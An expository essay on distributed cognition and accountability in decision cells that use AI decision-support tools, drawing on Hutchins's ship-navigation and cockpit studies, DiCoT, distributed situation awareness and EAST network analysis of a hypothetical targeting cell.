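# Distributed cognition and accountability in networks of AI decision-support tools

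## What distributed cognition studies, and what accountability adds

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats a group of people, together with the instruments and records they use, as the unit for studying thinking. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The two subjects have separate literatures, but both apply wherever a team with many tools makes a decision that can go badly wrong. Military targeting has become such a case because several AI tools may now contribute to a single decision.

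Suppose three people measure a long room for a carpet. The first holds the end of a plain tape against the far wall. The second pulls it tight at the near wall and calls out the number, and the third writes the number on a sketch and works out the area. The third person has the answer but never saw the tape. The first knows whether the tape lay flush but not what it read, and the second read it but couldn't see the far end past the sofa. None of them could have got the figure alone with that tape, and none could vouch for it alone. If the carpet arrives thirty centimetres short, two different inquiries can follow, one into how the wrong number came about and one into who has to answer to the customer.

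### The working group as the unit of study

Psychologists have mostly studied thinking within the individual. In *Distributed cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) proposed that the unit of study should include whatever takes part in the process. They argue that a process is not cognitive merely because it happens in a brain, and that one taking place between several brains can still be cognitive. They concede that the individual is sometimes the right unit, but hold that for other tasks it includes too much or too little. They name the bridge of a ship and the cockpit of an airliner as units they had found useful.

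Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, borrows a rule from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson for deciding where to put the boundary. A researcher should draw it so that nothing needed for the explanation is left outside, which usually means drawing it where little information crosses. The shouted numbers would cross a boundary drawn around only the person with the sketch, and the area of the carpet would go unexplained, so the boundary should include all three people, the tape and the sketch.

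Hollan and colleagues describe how cognitive work can spread across the members of a group, between people and material things, or through time, when the products of earlier events change later ones. The spread through time is easy to overlook. Someone who labelled training images for a machine-learning model two years ago contributes to a decision that relies on the model today, but will not be present when it is made.

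The method uses three main terms. A *representational state* is the form a piece of information takes at a given moment. The length of the room is first a position on the tape, then a shouted number, then a pencil mark on a sketch. *Propagation* is the movement of such a state from one person or artefact to another, usually with a change of form. An *artefact* is any made thing that holds or transforms information, from a paper log to a machine-learning model. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, Hutchins (1999) starts with a narrower definition, physical objects that people make to aid or improve cognition, and acknowledges that there is no wide agreement on the limits of the category. He treats computers as a special class because they may mimic parts of human thinking as well as reorganise it.

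People can easily misdescribe what an artefact does for its user. Hutchins's example in *Cognition, Distributed* is a navigator who must calculate speed from distance and time. If a ship covers 1,500 yards in 3 minutes, an experienced navigator sees at once that it is making 15 knots, because one knot is roughly 100 yards every 3 minutes. That shortcut doesn't help with 4,000 yards in 7 minutes, so the navigator uses a nomogram, a sheet with three logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. Logarithmic scales turn division into subtraction of lengths, so a straight edge laid through the two known values crosses the third scale at the answer, here about 17 knots.

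A navigator using a nomogram performs a division by lining up a ruler and reading a scale. Hutchins distinguishes the skill a person needs to use the artefact from the computation the person achieves with it. This distinction matters much more for AI tools than for nomograms, because a navigator who doubts the nomogram can do the division on paper. An analyst who sees "0.87" beside a vehicle in a satellite image has also only read a number, and can look at the image again but cannot recalculate the number.

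Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego, came to distributed cognition through fieldwork. *Studying Cognition in the Wild*, his own list of projects, dates his navigation research to between 1978 and 1985 and the start of his aviation research to 1989. He dates the name "distributed cognition" to the mid-1980s, but the approach drew on older ideas, including the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's claim that children first exercise higher mental functions with other people and only later alone. Hutchins published his book *Cognition in the Wild* in 1995. He made perhaps the plainest case for the method that same year in the paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, where he observes that researchers can only infer what is inside a pilot's head but can look inside a cockpit and watch the cards, dials and spoken call-outs the crew rely on. In 2000, Hollan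 and colleagues proposed the approach as a new foundation for designing computer systems.

People often confuse distributed cognition with the extended-mind thesis in philosophy. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that the environment can play an active role in driving a person's cognitive processes, so that parts of it belong to those processes. Their claim is about the boundaries of one person's mind, whereas Hutchins's navigation team has no such person at its centre. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, argues that distributed cognition accepts the extended-mind claim and, to be a theory of human cognition, must also accept the more contentious claim that a whole team with its tools can be an agent. He sees no such difficulty for researchers who only want to understand a particular workplace and the role of information technology in it. Research on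 targeting cells can limit itself to that aim.

### AI tools in a decision cell

A *decision cell* consists of the people, tools, records and procedures that together produce one kind of high-stakes decision. Emergency dispatch rooms and targeting cells are examples. An *AI decision-support system* is an AI tool whose output informs a human decision but does not carry it out. That last condition matters for policy because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to people, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They think policymakers have neglected such software because of a mistaken presumption that it leaves human judgment intact.

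In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when such systems relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead of writing the rules by hand. The paper faults critics for talking about "AI" in general, because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. That criticism seems right for anyone who wants to know what a tool contributed to a decision, and the simplest remedy is to ask what goes into the tool and what comes out.

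| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One item, such as an image, a recording or an intercepted message | A label, usually with a score |
| Ranking tool | A set of candidates, with some information about each | The same candidates in order of priority |
| Data-fusion platform | Many feeds of different kinds, sometimes including the outputs of other tools | A joint record or map, often with alerts |
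| Language model | Text, and in many models images: a question or instruction, often with documents | New text, such as a summary, a briefing or an answer |

These outputs mislead in different ways. If a classifier has labels only for military vehicles and none for "something else", it will label a combine harvester as a military vehicle, perhaps with a low score. A ranking puts one candidate first even when every candidate is a mistake. On a fused map, a radar track and a social-media post can appear side by side and look equally reliable. A language model's summary may read just as smoothly when the reports it is based on were doubtful.

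One product can do several of these jobs. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, Palantir's data-integration platform, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media. Its computer-vision models detect and track objects, and its language-processing models search written material. According to Palantir, the platform can also send alerts when user-defined conditions are met, and users can question it in plain English. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny. They put Clearview AI's face-recognition system at the narrow end of the range. The company says the system uses 10 billion images, but its overall reliability remains unclear.

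A *tool network* is a set of AI tools and databases in which the output of one is an input to another. In a hypothetical case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask a system for targets, and it combines intercepted communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and posts by nearby civilians. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilian surroundings for each entry. An analyst picks an entry and asks for strike options, and the system matches available platforms with munitions. A commander then authorises or refuses the strike. In Hutchins's terms, the entry is a representational state that has already propagated a long way. The note on sources shows some of that history, but most of it is not on the screen, including whatever the system left out of the list.

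### Five things that people call responsibility

When such a decision goes wrong, people who ask who was responsible may mean several different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a drunken sea captain who was responsible for his ship in one sense and for its loss in another. The example of the short carpet illustrates five senses of "responsible".

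*Causal responsibility* is the extent to which a participant's action or omission made a difference to the outcome. If the tape slipped away from the far wall, the person holding it made a difference, and so did the person who called out the number without asking whether the end was in place.

*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that go with a position, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. If the shop's fitter must measure twice before an order, that duty holds whether or not the carpet fits. In practice, people can take on more than their job description covers. Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on naval ships for *Learning from Error* and found that each member seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process he could contribute to, beyond his own task.

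*Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame, and it depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do. A helper who held the tape as well as anyone could, but was never told that it must lie flush, may have caused the error without deserving blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine's part in a harm seems to leave nobody who deserves the blame.

*Legal liability* is exposure to a penalty or a duty to compensate under the law. The shop may owe the customer a new carpet even if nobody who works there behaved badly.

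*Accountability*, finally, is about who must explain what to whom. The fitter may have to explain the measurement to the manager, and the manager to the customer. People can be asked to explain even when no one is at fault. For example, an auditor may ask how the shop measures rooms in a year when every carpet was the right size.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a body of professional peers. One actor may face several forums with different demands, such as a court that judges whether the conduct was lawful and professional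 peers who judge whether it was competent.

Accountability in this sense is more demanding than it sounds. A commander who files a full report that nobody reads has not explained the decision to any forum, and an inquiry that can neither question witnesses nor affect anyone's career is barely a forum. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a common proposal, that the Pentagon designate a specific individual in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI systems generate targets or recommend lethal force. This identifies an actor but leaves open which forum will question that individual, and with what powers. The individual also needs enough information to justify the decision. An officer who approved the fourth entry on a ranked list, and knows only that it was fourth, can report the approval but cannot justify the target. In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways do ask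 for logs and readable traces of the system's reasoning, which would help if the traces are faithful to what the system computed.

A map of how information moved through the cell would help both the officer and the forum, because it can show who had which piece of information, in what form and when. But it will not show who must answer, because the method describes people and instruments in the same terms. Blomberg reports that Hutchins wanted a language for cognitive events that stays the same when the description moves from a person to an instrument. In that language, a navigator and a bearing log both hold representational states. Treating them alike helps explain how a ship finds its position, but it leaves out the fact that a court can cross-examine only the navigator.

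The method also works best on what an observer can see. In the cockpit paper, Hutchins says that a researcher can learn a good deal about such a system without any account of the processes inside individual pilots. But blame often depends on those processes, such as whether the officer believed the label or doubted it and kept quiet. The method was developed to explain how teams succeed, and it can also trace a failure back through the sketch and the shouted number to the slipped tape. It can't establish whether the helper, the fitter or the shop owes the customer an explanation, because that depends on duties and powers, which even a film of every movement of the tape would not record.

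## How researchers trace knowledge through people and instruments

To learn how a team reached a result, a researcher can follow one piece of information from its source to its use. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed Hutchins's navigation study alongside Keller and Bazerman (1996) in *Review Symposium*, took the study's first rule to be that researchers should follow representations as they change, rather than the mental activity of individuals.

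This kind of fieldwork is called *cognitive ethnography*. An ethnographer spends long periods with a group to learn how its members understand their own activity. A cognitive ethnographer does the same but asks narrower questions about which information people use, what form it takes and how they change it.

The researcher starts by choosing a task with a recognisable product, such as a position on a chart or an ambulance sent to an address, and draws the boundary of the system wide enough to include everything needed to explain how the task is done. Sometimes a better task turns up than the one planned. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins recalls boarding a US Navy ship in November 1980 to study its steam plant operators. He then spent most of a day on the navigation bridge as the ship came in to Seattle, and the book grew from that day.

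Next, the researcher observes the work, preferably recording sound and video, because a spoken number lasts about a second. The researcher must also know the trade well enough to understand what people are doing. Hutchins had many years of practical experience in ocean navigation. For his aviation research, he made over 100 flights as an observer in airline cockpits, and he held a commercial pilot's certificate. The researcher uses the notes and recordings to list each representational state in order, with the person or artefact that turned it into the next one. For each state, the researcher then asks where the team stored the information, who could check it, where it could get lost and how anyone corrected it.

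### From a landmark to a line on a chart

Hutchins's main case is the navigation team of a helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. Near land, up to ten people work out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. According to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, they work in four connected places: the charthouse, the pilothouse and a sighting position on each side of the ship. On a signal over the intercom, the two pelorus operators at the sighting positions share the work of taking bearings on three landmarks. A bearing is the direction of a landmark in degrees clockwise from north. Each bearing then passes through the following states.

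| Representational state | Where it is | What turns it into the next state |
|---|---|---|
| A landmark in line with a mark on a compass scale | The alidade, a sighting device | The pelorus operator reads the scale |
| A spoken number | The intercom | The recorder writes it down |
| A written number | The bearing log | The recorder reads it aloud and the plotter sets it on the hoey, a kind of protractor with an arm |
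| An angle | The hoey | The plotter lines the hoey up with the landmark on the chart and draws along it |
| A pencil line | The chart | The plotter draws two more lines and looks at where they cross |

The three lines should cross at a point, but they usually form a small triangle. If the triangle is large, the plotter knows that at least one bearing is wrong. The people at the sighting positions can't see this, because each has only a few of the numbers and none of the lines. The log helps the plotter catch a different kind of mistake. Because it keeps a written record of the spoken bearings, the plotter can check whether the 076 on the hoey was 067 in the log.

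Team members' overlapping knowledge is another safeguard, one that isn't built into any instrument. Seifert and Hutchins describe how novices start with the simplest jobs, which involve gathering the sightings, and later move to jobs further along the path the information takes. So a plotter has often done the work of the people whose numbers he receives, and knows how those numbers go wrong. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, gives this overlap as the reason the team can survive the failure of one member. Despite this overlap, Bazerman points out that no one on the bridge is aware of everything in the process at any one moment, and that even the experienced navigator works mainly by inspecting charts and logs.

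### When the gyrocompass failed

The scale on the alidade normally shows bearings from true north directly, because it takes its direction from the ship's gyrocompass. *Gyrocompass Error*, a Navy training text, describes the modern gyrocompass as extremely accurate but warns that one power failure can make the whole system useless. The crew must then use the magnetic compass, which works without electricity, and correct its readings.

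A magnetic compass points to magnetic north, and *variation* is the angle between that and true north at a given place. The iron in the ship also pulls the needle aside by an amount that changes with the ship's heading, and navigators call this error *deviation*. Without the gyrocompass, the pelorus operators can report only a *relative bearing*, the angle from the ship's bow clockwise to the landmark. To get a line for the chart, somebody has to add four numbers:

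compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing = true bearing

Easterly corrections are added and westerly ones subtracted. Suppose the compass reads 325°, the deviation on that heading is 3° east, the local variation is 14° east, and a lighthouse lies 112° clockwise from the bow. The first three numbers add up to the ship's true heading, 342°. Adding 112° gives 454°, and subtracting a full circle of 360° gives the lighthouse's true bearing, 094°.

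If the team forgets the deviation, the answer is 091°. With the lighthouse 2,000 yards away, those three degrees move the line by about 105 yards. All three bearings are off by the same three degrees, which generally makes the triangle on the chart larger and so reveals the mistake. But if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the three wrong lines still meet at a single point, some way from the ship.

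The *Palau* lost steam on its way into San Diego harbour, which knocked out its electrical power and gyrocompass. Hutchins was recording on the bridge. The plotter and the recorder now had to do the sum for every landmark without a routine. They tried 13 different orders of the terms, according to *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a UC San Diego course guide to the chapter on the incident. The orders varied because the numbers reached different people at different times. The plotter got the compass heading and the recorder got the relative bearings from the sighting positions, so each tended to start with a number he remembered or had just heard.

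After the 12th bearing the plotter could no longer keep up with the mental arithmetic and fetched a calculator. During the 16th he handed it to the recorder and told him what to add. Hutchins found that the calculator changed who did which part of the work but made the team neither faster nor more accurate. The two men left deviation out of the first 24 bearings, until they realised that the omission was causing large errors.

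After thirty-odd bearings, the navigators settled on a good method. They added compass heading, deviation and variation once, then used the sum for all three landmarks. Adding all four numbers separately for each landmark takes nine additions. The new method takes five, two for the shared sum and one more for each landmark. One worker can also prepare the sum while the other waits for the sightings. Around the 42nd bearing, they began to call this sum the "total".

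Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, concludes that the organisation discovered this solution before any of its members did. He allows that conscious reflection produced some of the team's response, but denies that anybody designed the new arrangement as a whole. His evidence is the order of the terms in successive bearings, which establishes that the men were using the method steadily before they had a word for it. It can't rule out that one of them had already worked the method out and said nothing. Hutchins also studied only one team during one emergency, so other teams may well adapt more deliberately.

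The record is valuable even to someone who doubts that conclusion. Both men could presumably have recited the correct formula to an inquiry the next day, and the inquiry might then have assumed that they had used it, though they had not for the first 24 bearings. A procedure manual and an honest interview might not have revealed this. The recording shows which numbers the men added, in which order, and when they first included the missing term.

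### What the cockpit holds, and which errors it exposes

The navigation study follows a team that had to improvise, while Hutchins's cockpit paper covers a task that airline crews perform in nearly the same way on every flight. An airliner's wings don't give enough lift at low speed, so the pilots extend movable surfaces, called slats and flaps, as they slow down to land. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft flies much slower than that, the wing can lose its lift close to the ground. The crew must therefore work out the speeds for each landing and act on them while busy with other tasks.

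The pilots of an MD-80 jet work out their approach and landing speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they still have time. One pilot flies the aircraft. The other reads the gross weight on the fuel panel, for example 121,600 pounds, and turns to the booklet's card for 122,000. The card in the paper lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted and 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with full flaps. The second pilot reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then mark four of them on their own airspeed dials by sliding small pointers, known as speed bugs, around the rims. Later, when the needle nears each bug, they know it is time to change the slat or flap setting.

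| Part of the system | What it holds | Error that it can make visible |
|---|---|---|
| Speed card | One weight and the speeds for it, in view of both pilots | The wrong card, because its weight doesn't match the fuel panel a few inches above |
| Spoken speeds, read back by the other pilot | The speeds, for as long as it takes to say them | A misheard number |
| Speed bugs | The chosen speeds as positions on two dials, until the landing | A bug in the wrong place, because the two dials disagree with each other or with the card |
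| Call at 500 feet | The height, the gap between actual and intended speed, and the rate of descent | A drift in speed that the flying pilot may have missed |

The call at 500 feet might be "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means the plane is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute. The pilot who is flying needs to look at other things at that point, so the other pilot turns a position on a dial into spoken words.

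To work out the "plus four", the colleague could subtract one speed from another, but it is easier to look at the "salmon bug", an orange pointer on the same dial that marks the intended speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle touches any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. An engineer who had written the specification for a similar dial on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification didn't fix the width of the base. The drawings only showed the base fitting between two large marks, so that it would never hide more than one of them. Pilots had found a use for the instrument that its designers hadn't planned, and a researcher with only the design documents would not have known about it.

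The table lists errors that a crew could notice, but neither it nor the paper shows how often crews do notice them. Hutchins describes his account as somewhat stylised, and in all his flights he never saw a crew fail to compute and set the speeds. He also thinks it is probably impossible to predict how many further checks a required check will set off, because that depends on how much time the pilots have and whether they feel that things are going well. All the checks start from the weight on the fuel panel. If that number is wrong, the card, the bugs and the calls will still agree with one another, but the speeds will be wrong.

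### A method that other people can use

Hutchins's studies are hard to copy. Critics complained that distributed cognition offered no explicit method and that applying it required skills that took years to learn. Dominic Furniss and Ann Blandford, human-computer interaction researchers at University College London, published DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork) in 2006 to try to remedy this. It breaks the analysis into several models of the same workplace, each with principles taken from the earlier literature.

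The information-flow model shows who passes what to whom, through which channel and in what form. The physical-layout model shows what people can see, hear and reach from where they sit. In the artefact model, the analyst examines how a particular screen, form or board helps or hinders the people who use it. The social-structure model covers roles, goals and overlapping responsibilities. The last model covers how the system developed, since a workplace's odd features often have historical explanations.

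Furniss and Blandford developed DiCoT in the control room of the London Ambulance Service. Call takers there question callers and enter the details into a computer. Each part of the city has its own desk, where an allocator decides which ambulance to send and colleagues speak to the crews by radio and telephone. Wong and Blandford (2001), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Emergency Ambulance Command and Control*, had already studied how experienced dispatch staff at the same service make decisions in real conditions. DiCoT shifted attention from the decision-maker to how information moves among the people and equipment involved in the decision.

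In these terms the allocator is an *information hub*, where several channels meet and somebody has to combine their information. The colleagues at the desk act as *buffers* by taking messages that would otherwise interrupt the allocator, dealing with some and holding others until a better moment. This protects the allocator's attention, but it also makes each allocation depend partly on what a colleague chose to pass on, and when. Someone who asked only the allocator about a bad decision would miss the colleagues' influence.

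The layout model includes overhearing, which a diagram of messages leaves out. People at one desk overhear each other, and an allocator can learn from half of a radio conversation that a crew is in trouble. If a manager moves the radio operators to another room and gives them a good messaging system, every official message still gets through, but the overhearing stops. Furniss and Blandford used their models to look for weaknesses in the existing system and to reason about such changes before anyone made them. This reasoning takes little effort and is often sensible, but its conclusions remain predictions until someone makes the change.

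### Would another observer find the same thing?

One objection to this work is that its results depend on the observer. The researcher decides where the system's boundary lies, which gestures count as messages and when silence counts as agreement, so two competent researchers could watch the same shift and map it differently.

One remedy is to have several analysts work from the same material and compare their lists before discussing them. Some differences will remain, but the comparison helps separate those the tape can settle from those that depend on interpretation. Replaying the tape can settle whether the recorder said "067", but not whether the plotter's silence meant that he had checked the number, which may be what people dispute after an accident.

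This remedy needs recordings. Latour thought that Hutchins, with his video and tape recorders, had built a better laboratory on the deck of a ship than psychologists had ashore. UC San Diego's *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation* reports that Hutchins later digitised the videos with a grant from the Santa Fe Institute and analysed them again to see how the team coped with disturbances. This time he hypothesised that the team's robustness came partly from the way navigators use their bodies. His reanalysis shows that researchers can use a recording to correct or extend an earlier analysis, but also that the same tapes can support accounts with quite different emphases, even when the same person analyses them both times.

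Analysts can also test whether a description is consistent. Masci, Curzon and colleagues, in *Using PVS to support the analysis of distributed cognition systems* (2013), combined DiCoT with PVS, a program for checking arguments in formal logic, and applied them to a real emergency dispatch system. An analyst who writes a description in logic has to state assumptions that can go unstated in ordinary prose, such as that an allocator always sees a new call. The program can then check whether the statements are consistent and whether a suspected hazard follows from them. The paper reports that this also helped uncover situations that deserved further investigation in the field. I think this is a real but limited gain in discipline, since a consistent description of a control room can still be false.

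A tougher test of a map is to show a team's members the information it identifies as hidden from them. If the map is correct, their work should improve. Hutchins designed a new display for controlling an airliner's autoflight system, on the principle that important differences in meaning should be easy to see. According to UC San Diego's account of his aviation research, his group installed a prototype in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and compared it directly with the interface of the Boeing 747-400. In such a trial, the improvement the researcher expects may not appear. Even if pilots do better with the new display, the reason may be unrelated to the map, such as larger print. The result is the strongest evidence for the map when the researcher has predicted beforehand which mistakes will become rarer.

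### When the artefact is a learned model

These remedies work well for speed cards and bearing logs. A machine-learning model is harder, even for a careful team with good recordings.

The main trouble is that nobody can watch a classifier turn an image into a score. Any pilot can read the link between a weight and a speed on a printed card, but a classifier uses perhaps millions of numerical settings to produce a score of 0.87. An engineer can print out every setting and still be unable to say why the score wasn't 0.4.

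Researchers in distributed cognition have faced a similar problem with pilots' memories. Hutchins admitted that without more evidence nobody could know how long these memories lasted or how good they were. He first described everything around the pilots and then asked what was left for their minds to do. Researchers can study a model in the same way, and can also run it repeatedly on altered inputs. If the score stays at 0.87 after someone paints the vehicle out of the image, the model was responding to something else, perhaps the road. Such trials show what the output depends on in the cases tested. They offer much less assurance about future images, and an observer in a working targeting cell may not be allowed to run them.

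The cell also lacks a safeguard that the *Palau* had. A plotter who had once worked at the alidade knew from experience how a bearing could go wrong, but an analyst has no such experience of the classifier's work. The closest equivalent is an analyst who used to examine and label such images by hand and can still open the original. That person will catch some errors, but a model may fail on images that a human finds easy, so someone who knows the mistakes people make can't reliably predict the model's.

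A supplier may replace an AI model overnight, and the screen may look the same in the morning. A study of the model can therefore go out of date, whereas a study of a speed card should still hold a year later because the card stays valid for the aircraft's whole working life. If an image that scored 0.87 in March scores 0.61 in April, an analyst who has learned to trust scores above 0.8 will pass over a vehicle that he or she would have reported in March. Researchers therefore need to include each model's version and the date in their map of the cell, and check the affected parts again after an update. Language models are harder still to study because many can summarize the same report differently on the same day.

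A breakdown can reveal work that an instrument normally does out of sight, as it did on the *Palau*. While the gyrocompass worked, nobody on the bridge needed to add the four numbers, and an observer would have heard nothing about deviation. When it failed, the crew had to do the sum themselves, and an observer could hear them do it. A researcher can likewise learn about a tool by watching a cell when the tool is down. However, the navigators had an older compass and a formula to fall back on. A cell that has come to rely on software to search thousands of images may have no slower way of doing the same job, and its staff may look at fewer places instead.

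Finally, much of the exchange is between machines. The *Palau*'s crew reported bearings by voice, so others on the team could hear them and Hutchins could record them. When a classifier writes its label to a database and a ranking tool reads it, an observer in the room has nothing to hear or film. The label may pass through several tools and become a position on a list before an observer sees anything. Researchers have to reconstruct those earlier steps from technical documents and system logs, and can use the older methods only once somebody looks at the screen.

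## How network maps show who and what depends on whom

A list of representational states works well for a bearing, which follows one path from the landmark to the chart. In a targeting cell, many pieces of information move at once, so researchers who study such teams often draw a network instead. Each person or tool is a *node*, and an arrow, called a *link*, runs from each node to any node it passes information to. One map can show both a classifier sending information to a ranking tool and a lookout reporting to an officer, because both are drawn as links.

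### Pictures that differ but fit together

The best-known maps of this kind are based on a theory about *situation awareness*, the human-factors term for knowing enough about what is going on to act well. In 2006 Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed that this awareness is distributed across a system's members, both human and non-human. No member needs the whole picture, and two members may understand the same thing quite differently. Their understandings only have to be *compatible*, so that each member has what its own task requires and the tasks still work together. Members maintain this compatibility through *transactions*, in which one passes on information that another needs.

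In *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, Stewart, Stanton and colleagues applied the theory to the crew of an AWACS, a large aircraft that carries a radar and directs other aircraft. The same mark on the screen may be an unidentified aircraft to one controller and a fighter to guide to another. If each had to follow everything the other followed, both would probably do their jobs worse. According to Stanton (2023), one member can also make up for another's lapse, as when a pilot calls out "plus four" to a colleague who is looking away from the airspeed dial.

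Sorensen's *Distributed Situation Awareness* found that this kind of awareness correlated strongly with good task performance, and that the way a team was organised appeared to mediate the relationship. In her case studies, the more effective teams communicated a great deal and had a different pattern of transactions from the less effective ones. The causation could run either way, since a team that is coping well has more time to talk.

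### Endsley's objections

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, had earlier developed the standard account of situation awareness, which starts from the individual. A person perceives the relevant things, understands what they mean, and then projects what they will do next. For example, an air-defence operator sees a dot, realises that it is an airliner and expects it to turn before the border. Endsley defines a team's awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require.

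Endsley reviewed the rival theories, including the distributed one, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), and argued that the criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings. She answers critics who call the model static by saying that it includes a loop in which people act on their surroundings and then gather new information. Her definition of team awareness also never required team members to have identical pictures of the situation, so the distributed theory differs less from hers on this point than it may seem.

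The main disagreement is over whether tools can have awareness. In Endsley's account, only people can, so an unread warning on a screen makes no one aware. If one team member knows something critical but the member who needs it doesn't, the team's awareness has failed, however much information the system holds.

Supporters of the distributed theory reply, much as Hutchins did about pilots, that a researcher can record exchanges but not awareness inside someone's head. Other critics object to Endsley's idea of accurate awareness because it requires comparing a person's beliefs with the true state of the world. Investigators know that state after an accident, so they can easily blame the operator for "losing" an awareness that was possible only in hindsight.

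Endsley seems right that an unread warning should not count as known. But an investigator still needs to find out that the warning was on the screen, and the distributed theory is more useful for that. Stanton and his co-authors have since suggested choosing whichever model suits the problem. Salmon and Plant (2022) extend the theory to the situation awareness of advanced technologies, which many readers will think goes too far. A mapmaker can avoid this dispute by writing that a classifier *holds* a label and that an analyst *knows* it, and by checking that the analyst does know it.

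### Building the three networks

Stanton and colleagues first published the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), their method for drawing these maps, in 2005. DiCoT's models are mostly descriptive, whereas EAST produces networks that researchers can also measure. The original version combined several older techniques, but researchers now often build its three networks directly.

Researchers begin a network map by collecting data. In *Up periscope*, Stanton, Roberts and Fay studied ten teams in a simulator of a submarine's sound room and control room. The teams were returning to periscope depth, a manoeuvre that risks a collision with a ship on the surface. Recording a real team is slow and can disrupt its work, so some researchers rely on interviews and documents. For *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey used official papers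 and interviews with a single expert, who also commented on the networks while the researchers were drawing them.

Suppose a targeting cell has five members. A classifier labels vehicles in drone images, and a ranking tool puts the candidates in order. An analyst checks the list, a legal adviser reviews the proposed strike, and a commander approves or refuses it.

In the *task network*, each node is an activity, such as labelling images or reviewing legality, and links run from each activity to those that depend on it. The *social network* contains the members, both human and machine, that carry out the activities, and the messages they exchange. Stanton and Harvey even included the sea as a node in one social network, because it gave pilots feedback about their height.

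The nodes of the *information network* are pieces of information, such as a vehicle's type, its location, the date of the image and whether people are nearby. Links connect pieces of information that are relevant to each other. For example, the date is linked to the location because the vehicle may have moved since the image was taken.

Finally, the researcher combines the three by marking each piece of information with the members who hold it and the tasks that use it. The researcher might only then discover that the analyst has the date of the image but the commander never receives it, although the commander's decision depends on the vehicle still being there.

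### What the numbers measure

The cell's social network has eight links. The classifier sends labels to the ranking tool. Messages go both ways between the ranking tool and the analyst, between the analyst and the legal adviser, and between the analyst and the commander. The legal adviser also reports directly to the commander.

*Density* is the share of possible links that exist. Each of n nodes could send to n − 1 others, so if e is the number of actual links:

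density = e / (n(n − 1)) = 8 / (5 × 4) = 0.40

*Sociometric status* is a measure of how connected one node is:

sociometric status = (links received + links sent) / (n − 1)

The analyst receives three links and sends three, so the analyst's status is 6/4, or 1.5. The highest possible status is 2, for a node that exchanges messages with every other node.

*Betweenness* measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. For example, information has to pass through the analyst to get from the ranking tool to the commander. When two nodes are connected by several equally short routes, each route counts as an equal fraction.

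| Member | Links received | Links sent | Sociometric status | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ranking tool | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Analyst | 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 7 |
| Legal adviser | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Commander | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Stanton and Harvey call a node "key" if its status is more than one standard deviation above the average. Here the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the threshold is 1.2 and only the analyst exceeds it. A manager might conclude that the cell depends too heavily on one person, who may become ill or get behind on work.

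The density does not show which way information flows. If the commander sent questions to the legal adviser but no longer received the adviser's reports directly, one arrow would reverse and the density would still be 0.40. Yet all legal advice would now reach the commander through the analyst, who might shorten it.

Sociometric status depends heavily on what the researcher counts, and some researchers count every message instead of every link. If the classifier sent 200 labels in a shift, counting messages would raise its status from 0.25 to 50, even though the cell would still rely on it for the same work.

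The zeros for betweenness are the most misleading numbers in the table. The classifier scores zero because it is always at the start of a route, but every candidate on the list comes from it. The commander also scores zero, despite being the only member with the authority to approve a strike. Betweenness doesn't account for dependence on the classifier's evidence or for the commander's authority, so a researcher has to add both to the map separately.

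### Breaking a link

People can also use a network to look for possible failures in advance. In the *broken-links* version of EAST, the analyst removes one link at a time and asks what would go wrong if each piece of information it carries failed to arrive. Stanton and Harvey developed this version because they thought safety specialists attributed too many accidents to human error and too few to failures of communication. One of their examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, because nobody had told the crew on the bridge that they were open.

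The researchers first applied the technique to a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles, so that ships' crews can practise detecting them. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, the instrument that accurately measures height above the water, and one had struck the sea in 2000. The researchers identified seven agents, ten tasks and 25 pieces of information. They broke each of 19 social links and 12 task links in turn and listed 137 risks.

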